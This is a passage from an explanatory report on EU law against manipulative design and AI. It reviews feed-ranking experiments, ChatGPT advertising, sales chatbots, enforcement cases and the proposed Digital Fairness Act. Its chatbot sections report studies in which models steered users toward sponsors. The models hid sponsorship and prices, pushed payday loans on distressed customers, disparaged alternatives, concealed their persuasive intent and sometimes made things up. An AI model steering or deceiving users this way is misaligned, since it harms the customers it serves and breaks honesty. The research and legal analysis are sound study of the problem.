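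These effects are small, and the worse experiences are some evidence against the view that users would be happier with a more virtuous feed. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. It also mostly worked with the 30 to 50 items that each platform had already selected. A platform that redesigned its whole system might achieve more. The alternatives were also not meant to reduce compulsive use, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a different ranking could do that.

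Smaller experiments have found clearer effects on politics. In one on X, cited by Stray and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down the feed, and hostility fell by 2.1 points within ten days. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which a ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement made participants' reading more extreme than a neutral ranking did. The researchers tested the two features together, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from rewarding engagement alone.

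Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect on well-being. This is evidence that the ranking itself does not cause large psychological harm to the typical adult user. A few people could still be seriously harmed without a detectable change in the average, and the results are not evidence about minors. Both experiments also left infinite scroll and notifications largely unchanged, so they cannot rule out harm from the app as a whole.

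### Shopping recommenders

An online shop can build its own interests directly into its rankings. Suppose it ranks kettles by expected profit. A customer has a 5% chance of buying the first kettle, which earns the shop €4, and a 3% chance of buying the second, which earns it €10. The expected profits are 20 cents and 30 cents, so the shop puts the second kettle on top even though the customer is less likely to buy it. If the shop labels the list "recommended for you", customers may well assume the order reflects their needs.

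The best-known European cases come from competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rival services, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission had found that moving a result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half, which suggests that position strongly affects what people choose, regardless of the result's quality.

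Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. The Commission suspected it of favouring its own offers, and those of sellers who used its delivery service, when choosing which offer to feature on a product page. In 2022 Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally, and the Commission closed the case without finding a breach.

Both cases concerned unfair treatment of competitors, and neither established how much individual shoppers lost. They are good evidence that a platform can steer purchases through ranking, but weak evidence that this causes significant harm. Overpaying €5 for a kettle, for example, is a fair reason to complain but is unlikely to count as significant harm under Article 5.

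### Is scrolling a decision?

The ban covers only systems that change a person's decision. A purchase is plainly a decision, but scrolling for another half-hour may not be. A platform could argue that a user who loses track of time has not decided anything.

Oddly, that argument would make the platform safest when its design gave users the least occasion to think. Consumer law also supports the opposite view. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a transactional decision, and the ban covers more kinds of decision than the UCPD does. A court could follow the guidance or focus on more definite choices, such as opening the app after a notification or turning off a time limit.

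It is also unclear what an authority should compare the feed with to tell whether it changed users' decisions. A chronological feed is the obvious candidate, but the algorithm may already have influenced whom people follow. A feed based on stated preferences partly avoids this problem, but its content depends on what users are asked and when. The platform could also point out that any feed has to put something first.

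Even if each extra session counts as a decision, the harm from any one of them is usually trivial. Someone who scrolls 20 minutes longer than intended every day loses about 120 hours a year, but only 20 minutes to each decision. To show that the harm adds up, an authority would have to trace it through hundreds of small decisions and separate the effect of the ranking from boredom, habit and the wish to keep up with friends. The Commission has brought proceedings over addictive design under the DSA, which lets it act against systemic risks without identifying a particular decision that the design changed.

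## AI shopping assistants and advertising in chatbots

AI shopping assistants raise fewer legal doubts than feeds do, because a purchase is clearly a decision and the customer makes it while using the chatbot. In one large experiment, chatbots instructed to promote certain products changed about a third of people's choices. ChatGPT, the best-documented commercial product, instead shows advertisements beside its answers, where they probably have much less influence.

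### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, see ads. Each ad is labelled "sponsored" and separated from the answer, and OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. People on the free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

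The system picks an ad by comparing advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and ads the user has reacted to. Someone who asks about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers learn only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. At launch, OpenAI said it would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, and none near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

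In August, OpenAI announced the launch of ChatGPT ads in 31 European countries, including Germany, France and Italy, so the ban now applies to these ads (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). By the end of that month, ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers that had run campaigns rose from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, to over 100,000 in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

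Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model also runs the advertising. It interprets what the user wants over several messages, holds the auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. The ad system is therefore itself an AI system, even when a person wrote the ad. Most campaigns now bid per click or optimise their bids for an outcome, such as a purchase. In the earlier stock-warning example, this kind of target led the algorithm to favour a false message, so it matters a lot how well OpenAI screens out misleading ads.

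If the system works as OpenAI describes, it looks much like the personalised advertising that the European Commission permits, and the labels make the commercial purpose fairly clear. Ads shown to users in distress are harder to judge, because people tell ChatGPT a great deal about how they feel and the Commission objects to ads that secretly exploit shoppers' emotions.

OpenAI says its safeguards help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable and sensitive conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model could reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The question is fair because an ad for a weight-loss programme beside a recipe may comply with a rule about health topics and still reach someone desperate about their weight. WeightWatchers is among the advertisers whose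 results OpenAI has publicised.

Those publicised results are also the closest thing to public evidence of the ads' effects. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer than it did on average through paid search. For the wellness brand Dose, a measurement firm found a statistically significant increase in purchases, and 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. A company that sells advertising chose these examples, so they are weak evidence about the typical campaign. An ad can also change people's decisions about what to buy without manipulating them.

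### Sales assistants in online shops

Many shops and travel sites have their own chatbots. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and the travel assistants of Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com. Demand seems strong. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites figures showing that between 30% and 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% bought something with its help in December 2025.

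Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide the best field evidence on how such assistants affect sales in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. Between September 2023 and June 2024, they studied seven randomised experiments on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. In one experiment, a chatbot that customers could question before buying raised sales by 16.3% compared with a control group that had no live help. Using AI to refine searches or write product descriptions raised sales by only about 2% to 3%.

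Across the experiments, customers bought more often but did not spend more per order. They also did not return more goods or give lower ratings. If AI had raised sales mainly by misleading people, returns would probably have risen, although customers may not bother to send a cheap item back to a foreign seller.

New and less active customers responded most, perhaps because they had more to learn or because they were easier to persuade. Fang and colleagues think the chatbot could have worked in both ways, but they cannot separate the two with their data. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two advised it. The models, from 2023 and 2024, were also far weaker than today's. Still, the experiments give a reason not to treat higher sales as a sign of manipulation, since a competent human shop assistant would presumably have raised sales too.

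### Advertisements inside the answer

OpenAI says the ads shown beside ChatGPT's answers don't change those answers. A company could also let advertisers change the answer itself. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) uses the term "generative advertisements" for answers that depend on both the user's question and sponsored information. A coding assistant might use a commercial program when a free one would do, or a chatbot might draw on certain publishers because they have paid. The user sees no banner and may not suspect that anyone has paid.

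Wu and colleagues tested how 23 language models behave when a company wants them to advertise in this way. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, and its instructions suggested but did not require that it prioritise certain airlines, which paid the company a commission. In the main test, the model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

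Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to customers in well-paid occupations 64% of the time and to poorer customers 49% of the time. That difference may be somewhat reassuring, since richer customers can better afford the higher fare, but nobody had asked the models to base their recommendations on customers' wealth.

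To find out what drove the recommendations, the researchers varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, reads:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × ticket price)

The log-odds rise with the probability. The number α is the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, β is how strongly the burden on the customer reduces that tendency, and γ is how strongly the company's commission increases it. Suppose the two flights cost $300 and $580. The extra $280 is 28% of a customer's wealth if they have $1,000, but only 0.14% if they have $200,000. The commission on the more expensive ticket is $5.80 at a rate of 1% and $116 at 20%.

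Almost all the models had a moderate to high baseline tendency to favour the sponsor. Most also responded to the burden on the customer, but their response to the commission was less consistent. It seems that asking a model to favour an airline was enough, and that the amount at stake for the company mattered less. However, a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to respond to a higher commission.

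Some recommendations made no sense because the customer couldn't afford the flight. When customers had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time. When customers could afford neither, the figure rose to 32%.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. All the models brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but some models used flattering language. Grok 4.1 Fast presented the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of cases, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

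When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed the sponsorship, although it was otherwise among the models most favourable to customers. A booking site could add its own label, so customers of a real site might still learn that the flight was sponsored.

The most worrying result concerns payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice from a model instructed to promote well-known payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the loans at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time, which shows that a model can decline to promote a product despite such an instruction. An assistant that behaved like the other nine could also raise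 questions under Article 5(1)(b), which protects people in severe financial difficulty.

A company cannot rely on a simple instruction to prevent this kind of steering. When told to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the expensive flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, often more than 90% of the time, whether the instruction favoured the customer or the company. A company that wants to show it took suitable precautions would have to test the particular model it uses.

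No real customers took part, so these experiments show what models recommend but not whether anyone would follow the recommendation. They also used models that developers have since replaced. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work on twelve models and came within four percentage points of the original paper's central estimate for GPT-3.5. It also found three places where the original description left room for errors in setting up the tests.

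### When the chatbot tries to persuade

In early 2026, Salvi and colleagues ran a chatbot experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and did not tell most participants. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

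One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. One version of the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions were instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
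|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised it by another 34 points. So of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot, about 34 would have chosen one that wasn't sponsored if the chatbot had stayed neutral. This is very strong evidence for the ban's test of a changed decision.

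The five models did not differ significantly within any version, whereas in the flight experiments Grok and Claude had behaved very differently. These results are compatible because some models favour the customer when given a mild suggestion, but all of them seem to sell effectively when directly instructed to persuade. Choosing a cautious model therefore gives a company some protection against accidental steering, but does little for its customers if the company then tells the model to sell.

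### How the models sold books

Salvi and colleagues identified which of eleven persuasive strategies the models used in their book descriptions. They then compared how often the models used each strategy for sponsored books and for the other books in the same conversation.

The models praised almost every sponsored book in glowing terms but rarely praised other books that way. They were also much more likely to link a sponsored book to the tastes the reader had described, and to mention its popularity. They rarely made things up, but did so three percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others.

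Playing down the alternatives seems to have influenced participants' choices more than praising the sponsored books. The models added caveats and warnings to other books far more often than to sponsored ones, a gap of 55 points, and often described the other books flatly, giving little reason to choose them. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Caveats about the alternatives were the strongest predictor that a participant would choose a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions.

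The researchers did not randomise these strategies, so the analysis cannot prove which of them worked. For instance, the chatbot might have given more caveats to undecided readers, who might also have been easier to sway. Praise was nearly universal, so the study could hardly measure its effect.

Still, the pattern is awkward for an authority, which can easily check a false stock warning against the stock but will find no false statement in a lukewarm description of a good book. The authority would have to rely on the principle from the *Trento Sviluppo* judgment that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, or treat the technique as manipulative without calling it deceptive.

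In the main persuasion version, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias at all. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, only 14.6% noticed a bias. This version used fewer sales techniques and persuaded fewer people, but it still influenced choices much more than the neutral version did.

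### Were the readers worse off?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between any two versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced participants, because people who had merely given in to pressure would be expected to take the money.

That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet around two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar. Many of them evidently didn't want any of the books very much, and a test of this kind can't easily detect whether they wanted a sponsored book slightly less. The result does count against the idea that the persuasion left people with books they disliked.

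The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuasion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, but barely changed with the search page. Most people stood by their choice, but some apparently minded the persuasion once they knew about it.

The results may not carry over from books, which are cheap and harmless, to purchases such as a pension or a used car. People think harder about expensive purchases, but they also understand many of them less well than they understand novels. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, though real customers can. Each participant also shopped only once. Over months, customers might come to trust an assistant more or learn to discount its praise of products.

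The results could also understate the effect. The sponsored books were selected at random, whereas a real seller would promote products that suit the customer. Salvi and colleagues also relied on written instructions alone. Training a model to sell may change how it sells, as *Moloch's Bargain* suggests.

### Do labels protect users?

Telling customers that a chatbot is selling to them may not be enough to protect them. In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when they saw a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels on the books, compared with 61.2% without these disclosures. The difference was not statistically significant.

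Labels may still have some effect, because the margin of error allows for a fall of about 12 points in the share of participants choosing sponsored books. The researchers also ran the version with labels about two weeks after the one without, rather than randomly assigning people from a single group to the two versions. But even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of the participants choosing sponsored books, far above the 26.8% with the neutral chatbot.

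In an earlier experiment, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024, *GenAI Advertising*) built a chatbot that profiled each user from the conversation, picked a relevant product and advertised it within an ordinary answer. The 179 participants saw no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

Almost half of the people in the group with the label did not notice any ads. Others noticed the products but did not think of them as advertising. Very few clicked on the notice that explained the ads. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead, which suggests that a notice in the corner of the screen is in the wrong place. With only about 60 people in each group, these shares are rough estimates.

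In a study by Tang and colleagues, people rated chatbot answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that cares only about its ratings therefore has a reason not to label ads. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases, so it does not show that labels would have stopped anyone from buying.

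Labels probably work better in ChatGPT's current design, where ads appear in a separate box that readers can skip. When the sales talk is part of the advice, a label shows that a book is sponsored but not that the chatbot has been disparaging the other four. The most useful warning would describe what the chatbot is doing, but companies are unlikely to disclose that they have told it to find fault with the alternatives.

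Customers may be able to get better answers by asking for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a user request of about thirty tokens (roughly two lines of text) removed the preference for sponsors in all twelve models. The exception was harmful products such as predatory loans, where customers most need protection. A table plausibly helps because it leaves less room for praise and makes a missing price obvious. However, customers who don't suspect the chatbot of favouring a sponsor have no reason to ask for one.

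Labels carry more legal weight than these results would justify. Because the European Commission values openness, a company that labels its promotions has a better defence than one that hides them, even if labelling only slightly reduces its sales. The ban also covers open techniques that people cannot resist, but a chatbot that praises one novel and describes another without enthusiasm is unlikely to fall under it.

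### Decisions about money

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, comes closer to decisions with serious consequences. It covered finance, health and public policy. Participants stated their view on a question, discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro over at least five exchanges, and stated their view again. Two tasks then tested whether they would act on that view, one of which required them to commit money.

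In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive. The second version more closely resembles a company simply telling its chatbot to sell. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the study compared the chatbot with one-sided written material rather than balanced advice.

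Overall, the model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed between finance, health and public policy, and between countries. An authority that suspects a chatbot of manipulating people into buying investments should therefore not rely on experiments about politics or e-books.

The researchers also found that more frequent manipulation did not reliably mean more successful manipulation. This weakens the case for judging chatbots by tests that only count suspicious phrases, such as *DarkBench*, because a chatbot's score may not reflect how much it influences people.

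The experiment could not establish significant harm, because no ethics board would let researchers seriously harm participants. The researchers deliberately measured smaller effects and treated them as an indication of larger risks. That makes sense for a safety test, but establishing significant harm under the ban would require evidence from real customers.

### From the laboratory to the market

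None of this shows that any company gives its assistant instructions like those in the book experiment. The best-known failure of a real sales chatbot was a mistake that cost the company money. Wu and colleagues recall that Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund under a policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour the promise.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence, though, because customers never see the instructions. NYU Stern objects that nobody outside OpenAI can check whether training has subtly tilted ChatGPT's answers towards a product, however clearly the ads are labelled. The objection applies equally to a retailer's chatbot, and arguably more strongly, since a retailer doesn't promise neutrality. The brand bias in the *DarkBench* tests shows that a model may favour its developer's products even when no advertiser pays for the bias.

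Outsiders could look for signs that a chatbot favors advertisers by asking it the same questions from many accounts before and after a company starts to advertise. A sudden change in its recommendations would be suspicious. This test would probably miss steering that depends on a user's history or affects only a few customers. The AI Office can investigate more thoroughly because it can order OpenAI to give it access to ChatGPT. The instructions and logs would largely show whether ChatGPT steers users toward advertisers.

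Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, since an assistant that people distrust is worth little to advertisers. OpenAI calls trust its "North Star", and fewer people kept their books once they knew about the sponsorship, which suggests that the concern is justified. But the incentives are changing. Salvi and colleagues note that companies experimenting with sponsored content once described chat advertising as a "last resort". OpenAI now plans to explore letting businesses interact with customers "in more native ways" in ChatGPT. Depending on what that means, users could find it harder to tell ads from answers.

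If a shop in the EU instructed its chatbot the way the researchers instructed theirs, it could not defend itself by arguing that an algorithm cannot have a purpose. That is one of the best defences for companies whose systems learn to manipulate without being told to, but here the shop's own instructions would show the purpose. The shop would have to argue instead that one-sided advice is ordinary salesmanship, or that its customers had lost too little for the ban to apply.

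## Enforcement so far and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Regulators have used consumer law, the DSA and data protection law to fine or sue several of the world's largest online companies over manipulative design, mostly for tricks that need no AI. They could not enforce Article 5(1)(a) until 2 August 2026. The European Commission now wants to make consumer law much more specific through the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which it proposed on 11 November 2026. The proposal may change a good deal before it becomes law.

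### What regulators have acted against

The table gives the main step in ten prominent cases and the date of each step. Some cases were still open at that date, so the company may yet win.

| Company | Practice | Law | Step | Was an AI system part of the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (US) | Unclear sign-up to Prime, difficult cancellation | FTC Act and a law on online subscriptions | $2.5 billion settlement, September 2025 | No |
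| Uber (US) | Sign-up to Uber One without consent, difficult cancellation | The same two laws | FTC lawsuit, April 2025 | No |
| Epic Games (US) | Buttons that led to accidental purchases in *Fortnite* | FTC Act | $245 million for refunds, final order March 2023 | No |
| Epic Games (Netherlands) | Pressure on children to buy, misleading timers | UCPD | €1.125 million fine, May 2024 | No |
| Shein (EU) | False discounts and deadlines | UCPD and other consumer law | Notice from consumer authorities, May 2025 | No |
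| Temu (EU) | False discounts, false scarcity, a compulsory wheel-of-fortune game | UCPD and other consumer law | Notice from consumer authorities, November 2024 | No |
| X (EU) | "Verified" badges for anyone who pays | DSA | €120 million fine, December 2025 | No |
| TikTok (EU) | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, personalised feed | DSA | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 | Yes, the recommender system |
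| Meta (EU) | Possible addictive effects on children | DSA | Proceedings opened, May 2024 | Yes, the recommender systems |
| Luka, maker of Replika (Italy) | Unlawful use of personal data, no age checks | GDPR | €5 million fine, April 2025 | Yes, but the breach was not manipulation |

In both subscription cases, the FTC alleges that the company made cancelling difficult. According to the FTC, cancelling Prime took four pages, six clicks and 15 options, and cancelling an Uber subscription could take as many as 23 screens. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting that it broke the law. Of that amount, $1 billion was a penalty and the rest was for refunds. Both cases rest partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell subscriptions online to explain the terms, obtain informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

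The two Epic cases concern the same game but different tricks. The FTC objected to a confusing layout in which a single button press could make a purchase, for example when a player was trying to wake the game from sleep mode. The Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, objected to phrases such as "Get it now" in a shop that children used, and timers that misled players about how long items would stay on sale.

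The European actions against Shein and Temu are at an earlier stage. The network of national consumer authorities, which the Commission coordinates, told both companies which of their practices appeared to break EU law and asked for a response. Only the national authorities can impose fines, not the network itself. France separately fined Shein €40 million in July 2025 over misleading discounts.

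X's €120 million fine was the Commission's first under the DSA. Of the three breaches it covers, only the one involving the blue checkmark concerns manipulative design. The checkmark once meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account. After the company began selling it without a meaningful check, users could mistake a paying stranger for a verified person, which the Commission considered deceptive.

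The TikTok case is the most relevant to the ban. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok failed to assess properly how its design could harm users, including children, and that its screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. The personalised feed is one of the features at issue, so an AI system is central to the alleged breach. However, because this is a DSA case, the Commission does not have to show that the feed changed any particular decision. The Commission's proceedings against Meta raise similar concerns about Facebook and Instagram. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report on the proposal, reports that the Commission is also examining compulsive design at Snapchat.

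The Italian data protection authority found that Luka, the developer of Replika, had no valid legal basis for using people's data, explained its practices poorly and did not check users' ages. It did not decide whether Replika manipulates people, although companion chatbots are certainly AI systems. In the United States, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, protect children and earn money from engagement. The FTC was starting a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

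### How much the fines prove

These cases are good evidence that illegal manipulation extends beyond obscure websites. Prime and *Fortnite* are the main products of large firms with legal departments, and customers encountered the disputed designs in the ordinary course of buying or cancelling. But the cases don't show how common such designs are, because authorities choose targets with many customers and clear evidence, and some of the allegations remain unproven. The audits of shops and apps are a better guide to frequency.

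The cases also reveal little about AI, because a consumer authority does not need to know whether a script or a model set a false deadline. A "No" in the table therefore means only that the authority's case did not depend on AI; the company may still have used it. Shein and Temu both recommend products to each visitor, and an investigator with access to their software might find that a model also decides who sees which discount.

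Under the AI Act, an authority would have to look for manipulation. This would help show how much manipulation AI produces, but would make it harder for officials to win a case quickly.

### The ban since August 2026

The European Commission reported in May 2026 that the rules for enforcing Article 5 would not apply until 2 August, so web pages that describe AI Act fines from earlier that year are wrong. The July 2026 amendment added bans on sexual imagery but did not extend the manipulation ban to more dark patterns.

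On 3 August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement had begun the day before. It names no case under Article 5(1)(a). It stresses that enforcement depends on Member States properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources, but does not say how many have designated theirs. In May, governments were still doing so. A country without a working authority can do little about even a clear breach by a local shop or a small companion app.

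People can now report a suspected breach to the AI Office through an online complaint tool, and employees of AI companies can use a separate whistleblowing tool. The complaint tool covers only providers that the office supervises. A customer who thinks a small retailer's chatbot has manipulated them would normally have to complain to a national authority. The AI Office treats reports made through either tool as confidential, so it could be looking into a complaint without the public knowing.

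The AI Office can also act against manipulation through the rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers of these models must address systemic risks, which the European Commission says include harmful manipulation. If a model readily persuades people to make ruinous decisions, the office could ask what its developer did about the risk without first proving that a particular chatbot breached Article 5. This duty does not extend to shops that use the models.

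It is far too early to conclude that breaches of Article 5(1)(a) are rare, even if no authority has brought a case under it. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 and settled more than two years later. The Commission fined X two years after opening proceedings against it. Authorities have had four months to enforce the ban and have no precedents to work from.

If the lack of enforcement under Article 5 continues, it will be harder to interpret. It might mean that very few commercial AI systems do significant harm, as the narrow reading assumes, or that authorities are using other laws. An official who can stop a false stock warning under the UCPD has little reason to try Article 5 first. Cases in which an AI system clearly did serious harm would be better evidence. If authorities used consumer or data protection law even in those cases, the reason would probably be the ban's conditions or the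 authorities' limited resources, not a shortage of harmful systems.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit

The DFA would make the easier route even easier. The European Commission's explanation of the proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), describes two components. The first would turn the UCPD into a regulation that applies directly in every Member State, replacing 27 national versions of the same rules. The second would add new rules on dark patterns, addictive design, influencer marketing, personalisation, prices and contracts. The existing prohibitions on misleading and aggressive selling would carry over.

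Article 10 contains the general ban on manipulative interfaces. As quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid traders to run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. Much of this wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA, which already forbids manipulative interfaces but leaves a large gap.

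The DSA's ban on dark patterns applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not cover a shop that sells only its own goods. Article 25(2) also excludes every practice that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. Since the UCPD covers most ways of misleading a shopper, this exclusion removes much of what people would expect the ban to catch. For example, a marketplace's false warning that a pair of shoes is almost sold out falls under consumer law, not Article 25.

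Article 10 has no such exclusion and would apply to any trader with an online interface. The false warning about the shoes is already illegal, but authorities now have to work out which law applies. Article 10 would give them one clear rule for both marketplaces and ordinary shops.

| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | DSA, Article 25 | DFA, Article 10 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Online platforms | Traders with an online interface |
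| Must an AI system be involved? | Yes | No | No |
| Must significant harm be likely? | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine as a share of worldwide turnover | 7% | 6% | 6%, in cases the Commission brings |

A blacklist of dark patterns that are unfair in all circumstances would accompany the general ban. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Stanciuc adds false low-stock claims and pre-ticked extras. An authority would only have to show that a trader used one of these designs, not that the design was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

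The false stock warning for the €30 jumper probably falls outside the AI Act's ban, but it would be on this list whether a model chose it or a designer wrote it.

The persuasive chatbot from the e-book experiment is a harder case, because nothing on the reported blacklist covers an assistant that criticizes the books it has no reason to promote. An authority would have to use the general ban and argue that the conversation was manipulative or distorted what people bought. The blacklist would make simple tricks easier to punish but do little about persuasion that a model tailors to each customer.

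### How the blacklist could grow

The Commission could add to or change the blacklist of dark patterns through a delegated act, which it adopts itself within limits that the legislators set. Parliament or the Council can block such an act. At present, the UCPD's blacklist can grow only through new legislation. The argument for a faster procedure is strong, since companies can redesign a website in an afternoon.

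The procedure is also open to legal challenge. Under the EU treaties, legislators may delegate only the non-essential elements of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts the usual dispute over what counts as essential. A company affected by a new entry on the list could argue that banning a practice in all circumstances is too important for the Commission to decide alone.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), academics who had argued for such a mechanism before the proposal, welcome the Commission's power to update the blacklist but think it too narrow. They want it to cover the whole list, including practices that also occur offline, so that the law does not depend on a particular technology. They also object to the Act's name, because it would govern sales in physical shops too.

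Article 29 prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. It is aimed at traders who technically comply with a rule but defeat its purpose, such as by hiding the required cancel button at the bottom of a long page.

### Addictive design, chatbots and AI agents

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, these include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users switch these features off. The duty extends to features whose compulsive effect a company could reasonably foresee, so a company could not avoid it by saying it did not intend that effect.

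Article 3(3) of the proposal would also turn the Commission's guidance that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" into binding consumer law. The AI Act leaves open whether continued use counts as a decision. The proposal's definition would not apply to the AI Act directly, although a court might find it persuasive there.

Companion apps that plead with users to stay would come closer to breaking a specific rule. A blacklist entry on repeated attempts to reverse a decision might cover an app that responds to every goodbye with another appeal, and Article 17 might require a way to turn these appeals off. It is doubtful that either provision would cover a single guilt-inducing message, but that depends on wording that legislators can still change.

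The proposal also contains rules on AI agents, software that acts on a person's behalf, for example by comparing offers and placing an order. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether these rules would give consumers a high level of protection. This matters because a shopper who delegates a purchase may never see the page that misled the agent. The shopper also has to trust that the provider has not instructed the agent to favour a sponsor, as researchers instructed the flight-booking assistants to do.

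### Subscriptions, advertising and prices

Some of the more specific proposed rules respond to the kind of conduct at issue in the Amazon and Uber cases. Stanciuc reports that a free trial could not become a paid subscription unless the customer actively accepted, and that customers could cancel online in a few clicks. The rules would also make the identity theft offer in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment illegal.

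In games, children would need a parent's approval to use virtual currencies and would have no access to paid loot boxes, which contain random prizes. Adults could buy loot boxes or disable them, and sellers would have to disclose the odds.

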